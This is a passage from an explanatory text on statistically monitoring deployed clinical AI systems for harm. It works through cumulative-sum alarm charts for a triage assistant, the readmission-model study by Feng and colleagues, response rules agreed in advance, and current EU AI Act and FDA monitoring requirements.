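Suppose somebody rewrites the assistant's home advice and drops the line telling patients to call if they become breathless. Among high-risk patients sent home, the hospitalisation rate rises from 12% to 18%. The service has 2,000 patients a day, of whom 400 are at high risk and 40 of those go home. After each of these 40 outcomes, the chart updates a running total:

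*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*),

where *y* is 1 if the patient went to hospital within 30 days and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The reference value *k* lies between the acceptable rate *p*₀ and the rate worth detecting *p*₁, and the best choice is

*k* = ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)] / ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀)/(*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))],

or 0.148 here. Each hospitalisation adds 0.852 to the total and every other outcome subtracts 0.148. At a 12% rate the total keeps drifting back to zero, and at 18% it climbs by about 0.03 per patient.

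With a threshold of 16, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 12 years and needs about 450 affected patients, or 11 days' worth, to detect the fault. But the first affected patient's 30-day outcome is not available until day 30, so the alarm sounds on about day 41. By then 1,640 high-risk patients have gone home with the faulty advice, and it will have caused about 98 extra hospitalisations among them. Only 27 of these are among the patients the chart has counted.

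| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Alarm after the fault begins | Extra hospitalisations among patients sent home by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 months | 35 days | 84 |
| 12 | 21 months | 38 days | 91 |
| 16 | 12 years | 41 days | 98 |
| 20 | 80 years | 44 days | 106 |

Most of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes, so a strict threshold adds little harm. Raising it from 8 to 16 makes false alarms about 50 times rarer but adds 14 hospitalisations per real fault.

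Shortening the wait can help more. Of the high-risk patients sent home, 4% are in hospital by day three. If the fault also raises these early admissions by half, a chart that tracks them with the same false alarm rate needs more patients, about 1,220, because early admissions are rarer, but it signals on day 34 instead of day 41. Early admissions gave a misleading comparison of home advice with referral, but this chart avoids that problem because it compares patients sent home with earlier patients sent home. It would still miss a fault that harmed people only in the second week.

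Some faults show up in the system's actions before anyone is hurt. If an update doubled the share of high-risk patients sent home, the number sent home each day would rise from 40 to 80, well beyond the usual random variation of about 6. The operator would know the same day and could estimate the harm from the 4-point effect already measured.

The chart as described detects a rise in hospitalisations, whatever the cause. If a flu outbreak added 6 points to every high-risk patient's hospitalisation rate, the chart would raise an alarm as quickly as if home advice had become that much more harmful. The operator can avoid this by subtracting the change in the hospitalisation rate among high-risk patients referred on the same days. Because the assistant chooses between the two actions at random within this group, the corrected chart tracks the harm that home advice causes. The correction adds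 only about 8% to the variance, because nine times as many high-risk patients are referred as sent home.

### The readmission study

When doctors choose the action, the monitoring data carry the confounding described earlier. Feng and colleagues compared ways of monitoring their hospital readmission model under these conditions. The model predicts each patient's risk both with and without a follow-up appointment. They considered three criteria:

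| Criterion | What must hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Predictions of readmission, and of no readmission, come true often enough under each treatment | Slow to reveal a problem in a small group |
| Accuracy by subgroup | The same in every group chosen in advance | Depends on choosing the right groups |
| No over-confidence | No predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a set margin | Hard to interpret, and can react to a small group |

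Each criterion can use observational data, where clinicians treat as they see fit, or randomised data with known treatment probabilities. For average accuracy, the weighted chart for one treatment and for predictions of readmission is

*C*(*t*) = max over *τ* of Σ *gᵢ*(*c* − *rᵢ*/*pᵢ*), summed over patients *τ* to *t*.

Here *g* is 1 if the model predicted readmission under that treatment, *r* is 1 if the patient received the treatment and was readmitted, *p* is the propensity of the treatment, and *c* is the lowest acceptable share of correct predictions. As in IPS, *r*/*p* averages out to the readmission rate these patients would have if all of them received the treatment, and the sum grows when that rate falls below *c*. Taking the maximum over starting points *τ* excludes the good period before a fault from the sum. The triage chart does the same by never falling below zero. The full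 chart also takes the maximum over both treatments and both kinds of prediction.

With observational data, the hospital has to estimate *p* in a preliminary study after deployment. It also has to assume overlap and that it has recorded every confounder. The check for over-confidence uses no weights. For predicted risks below 50%, it adds up

outcome − predicted risk − margin.

With a predicted risk of 12% and a margin of 2.8 points, this is the triage chart, with *k* = 0.148. It controls false alarms without needing overlap, but with observational data it still assumes that the hospital has recorded every confounder. It has little power to detect faults in treatments that clinicians rarely choose.

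Feng and colleagues simulated 4,000 patients and changed the true risks suddenly at case 500. They changed either the risks with a follow-up appointment or the risks without one, for all patients, for a predefined group making up 40% of patients, or for a group making up 35% that matched none of the predefined groups. The affected risks moved 10 or 20 percentage points towards 50%. They set the limits so that 10% of runs would produce a false alarm over the 4,000 cases.

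A chart that did not adjust for clinicians' response to the predictions performed inconsistently. It was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but partly because acting on the predictions had already lowered the measured accuracy before anything went wrong. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the charts that adjusted for treatment, the check for over-confidence consistently had the most power, and its lead tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Which of the two accuracy criteria ranked higher depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a predefined group.

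Randomisation helped only in some settings. It sped up detection when the risks changed for patients with follow-up appointments, because clinicians scheduled few such appointments on their own. It slowed detection when the risks changed for patients without appointments, because it moved patients out of that group. It made little difference to the check for over-confidence. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital in this position could reasonably use that check with observational data.

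The advantage of the over-confidence check may be smaller elsewhere, because the simulated change moved risks towards 50%, which is the error the check is designed to detect. However, the limits Feng and colleagues set made the accuracy charts more sensitive than usual, and the check still did better. The simulation had only two patient variables, assumed that the estimated propensities were correct, and made each outcome available immediately.

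An alarm from this check also doesn't necessarily mean harm. If a group's predicted risk is 70% and its true risk falls to 50%, the predictions are too high, but fewer patients are readmitted. An operator interested in harm should count only risks that turn out higher than predicted. Even then, the chart monitors the model's predictions, not the effect of having the model. Feng and colleagues say that monitoring that effect would require a different kind of randomisation.

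*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes monitoring with existing data as an alternative when a holdout is difficult to run, as it is for the readmission model. It also covers CheckerBoard, a method that detects a change in a data stream and tries to determine whether the model caused it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether predictions alter outcomes, and adapts a one-time test for repeated use.

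*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for methods with guaranteed error rates. It criticises Bayesian change-point detection, which updates the probability that a change has occurred, for relying on well-calibrated prior beliefs that hospitals rarely have. It adds that the method shows when something changed but not where, so it gives investigators little help in finding the cause.

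### Many harms, small groups and new versions

An operator usually monitors many outcomes in many groups. With 20 independent charts, each with an 8% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 81%. Dividing the 8% among the charts brings the total back to about 8%. For the triage fault, this means raising the threshold from 16 to about 22, which delays the alarm by only five days. Lindon and colleagues provide *p*-values that stay valid however often the operator checks the data, so the operator can instead control the share of alarms that are false.

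Harm is harder to detect when it is confined to a small group. Suppose the missing line harms only a tenth of the high-risk patients sent home, perhaps those with asthma. The overall rate rises from 12% to 12.6%, which is below the reference value of 14.8%, so the overall chart will probably not raise an alarm. A separate chart for patients with asthma would detect the fault after about 300 of them, even with the same yearly false alarm rate. But only four go home each day, so this takes 74 days on top of the 30-day wait.

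If the operator updates the assistant every two weeks, it replaces each version before that version's first patients complete their follow-up. The operator should therefore keep a separate chart for each version and continue adding outcomes after the version has been replaced, because later versions may have inherited its faults.

Another chart should run across all versions and compare them with a fixed baseline, such as referral. Lindon and colleagues report a strong concern that small losses of quality accumulate over many releases. An ordinary A/B test can easily miss an increase of 40 hospitalisations per 100,000, but ten releases with that increase would add 400, nearly doubling the assistant's original harm of 460.

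### Agreeing on the response in advance

If the operator decides how to respond only after an alarm, the people who built the system have every reason to explain the alarm away. A written rule for the triage service could look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 22 or more than 58 high-risk patients sent home in a day | Check the software the same day |
| Chart passes 8 | Investigate: read cases, check the logging and labels, compare versions |
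| Chart passes 16 | Restrict: refer all high-risk patients until the cause is known |
| Investigators trace the cause to a release | Roll back to the last version without the fault |

The restriction uses 40 extra appointments a day. If the alarm is real, it prevents 4 hospitalisations a day, because the risk for these 40 patients falls from 18% to 8%. If the alarm is false, it still prevents 1.6, because home advice was always worse than referral for them. Suppose the operator considers one hospitalisation as bad as the loss of 15 appointments. Forty appointments are then worth 2.67 hospitalisations, and the restriction is justified if the probability *q* that the alarm is real satisfies

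1.6 + 2.4*q* > 2.67,

which means that *q* must be above 44%.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often real faults happen. If one happens every two years, about 85% of alarms at the threshold of 16 are real, so the operator should restrict the assistant immediately. At the threshold of 8, false alarms come about four times a year and only 11% of alarms are real, so it makes sense to investigate first. If real faults happened once in 20 years, only 37% of alarms even at the threshold of 16 would be real. A more severe harm, such as death, would justify acting on weaker evidence.

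Rolling back requires a safe version to return to, and withdrawing the assistant altogether could do harm if nurses are out of practice. The operator should also contact patients who have already received the faulty advice. When the triage alarm sounds on day 41, about 1,200 high-risk patients sent home in the previous 30 days are still in follow-up, and a phone call could keep some of them out of hospital.

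### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them but doesn't specify a statistical method. Under the current text of *Article 72* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so they can evaluate whether it still complies with the law's requirements. They also need a written monitoring plan, and their effort should be proportionate to the risks.

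The duty has little practical force yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027.

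The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes a section on monitoring performance, but the agency notes that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. Finalising the draft is a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The director of the agency's device centre told MedTech Dive that drift, bias and hallucination can affect patient outcomes.

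The rules for updates are more developed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer with an authorised change control plan can make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to include monitoring in the plan and to carry out the changes exactly as described. The plan is therefore a natural place to set thresholds for restricting or withdrawing an update. The FDA is still gathering views on such thresholds, and in September 2025 it asked for comments on what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*.

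The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and sets no policy. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists the paper's ideas for monitoring: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. None of the three methods compares patients' outcomes with what would have happened under another policy, so closer monitoring with these methods would not measure a device's effect on patients.

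Neither the EU's monitoring article nor the FDA's draft calls for a causal estimate of harm. A provider could apparently satisfy both with accuracy figures, which can improve while more patients die. Separate American rules on reporting injuries come closer, because they cover cases where a device caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or may have done so. But these reports concern individual incidents. In the original triage log of 100,000 patients, 240 high-risk patients went to hospital after home advice. The advice may have contributed to any of these cases but caused only 80, and reviewing individual records could not reliably show which ones.
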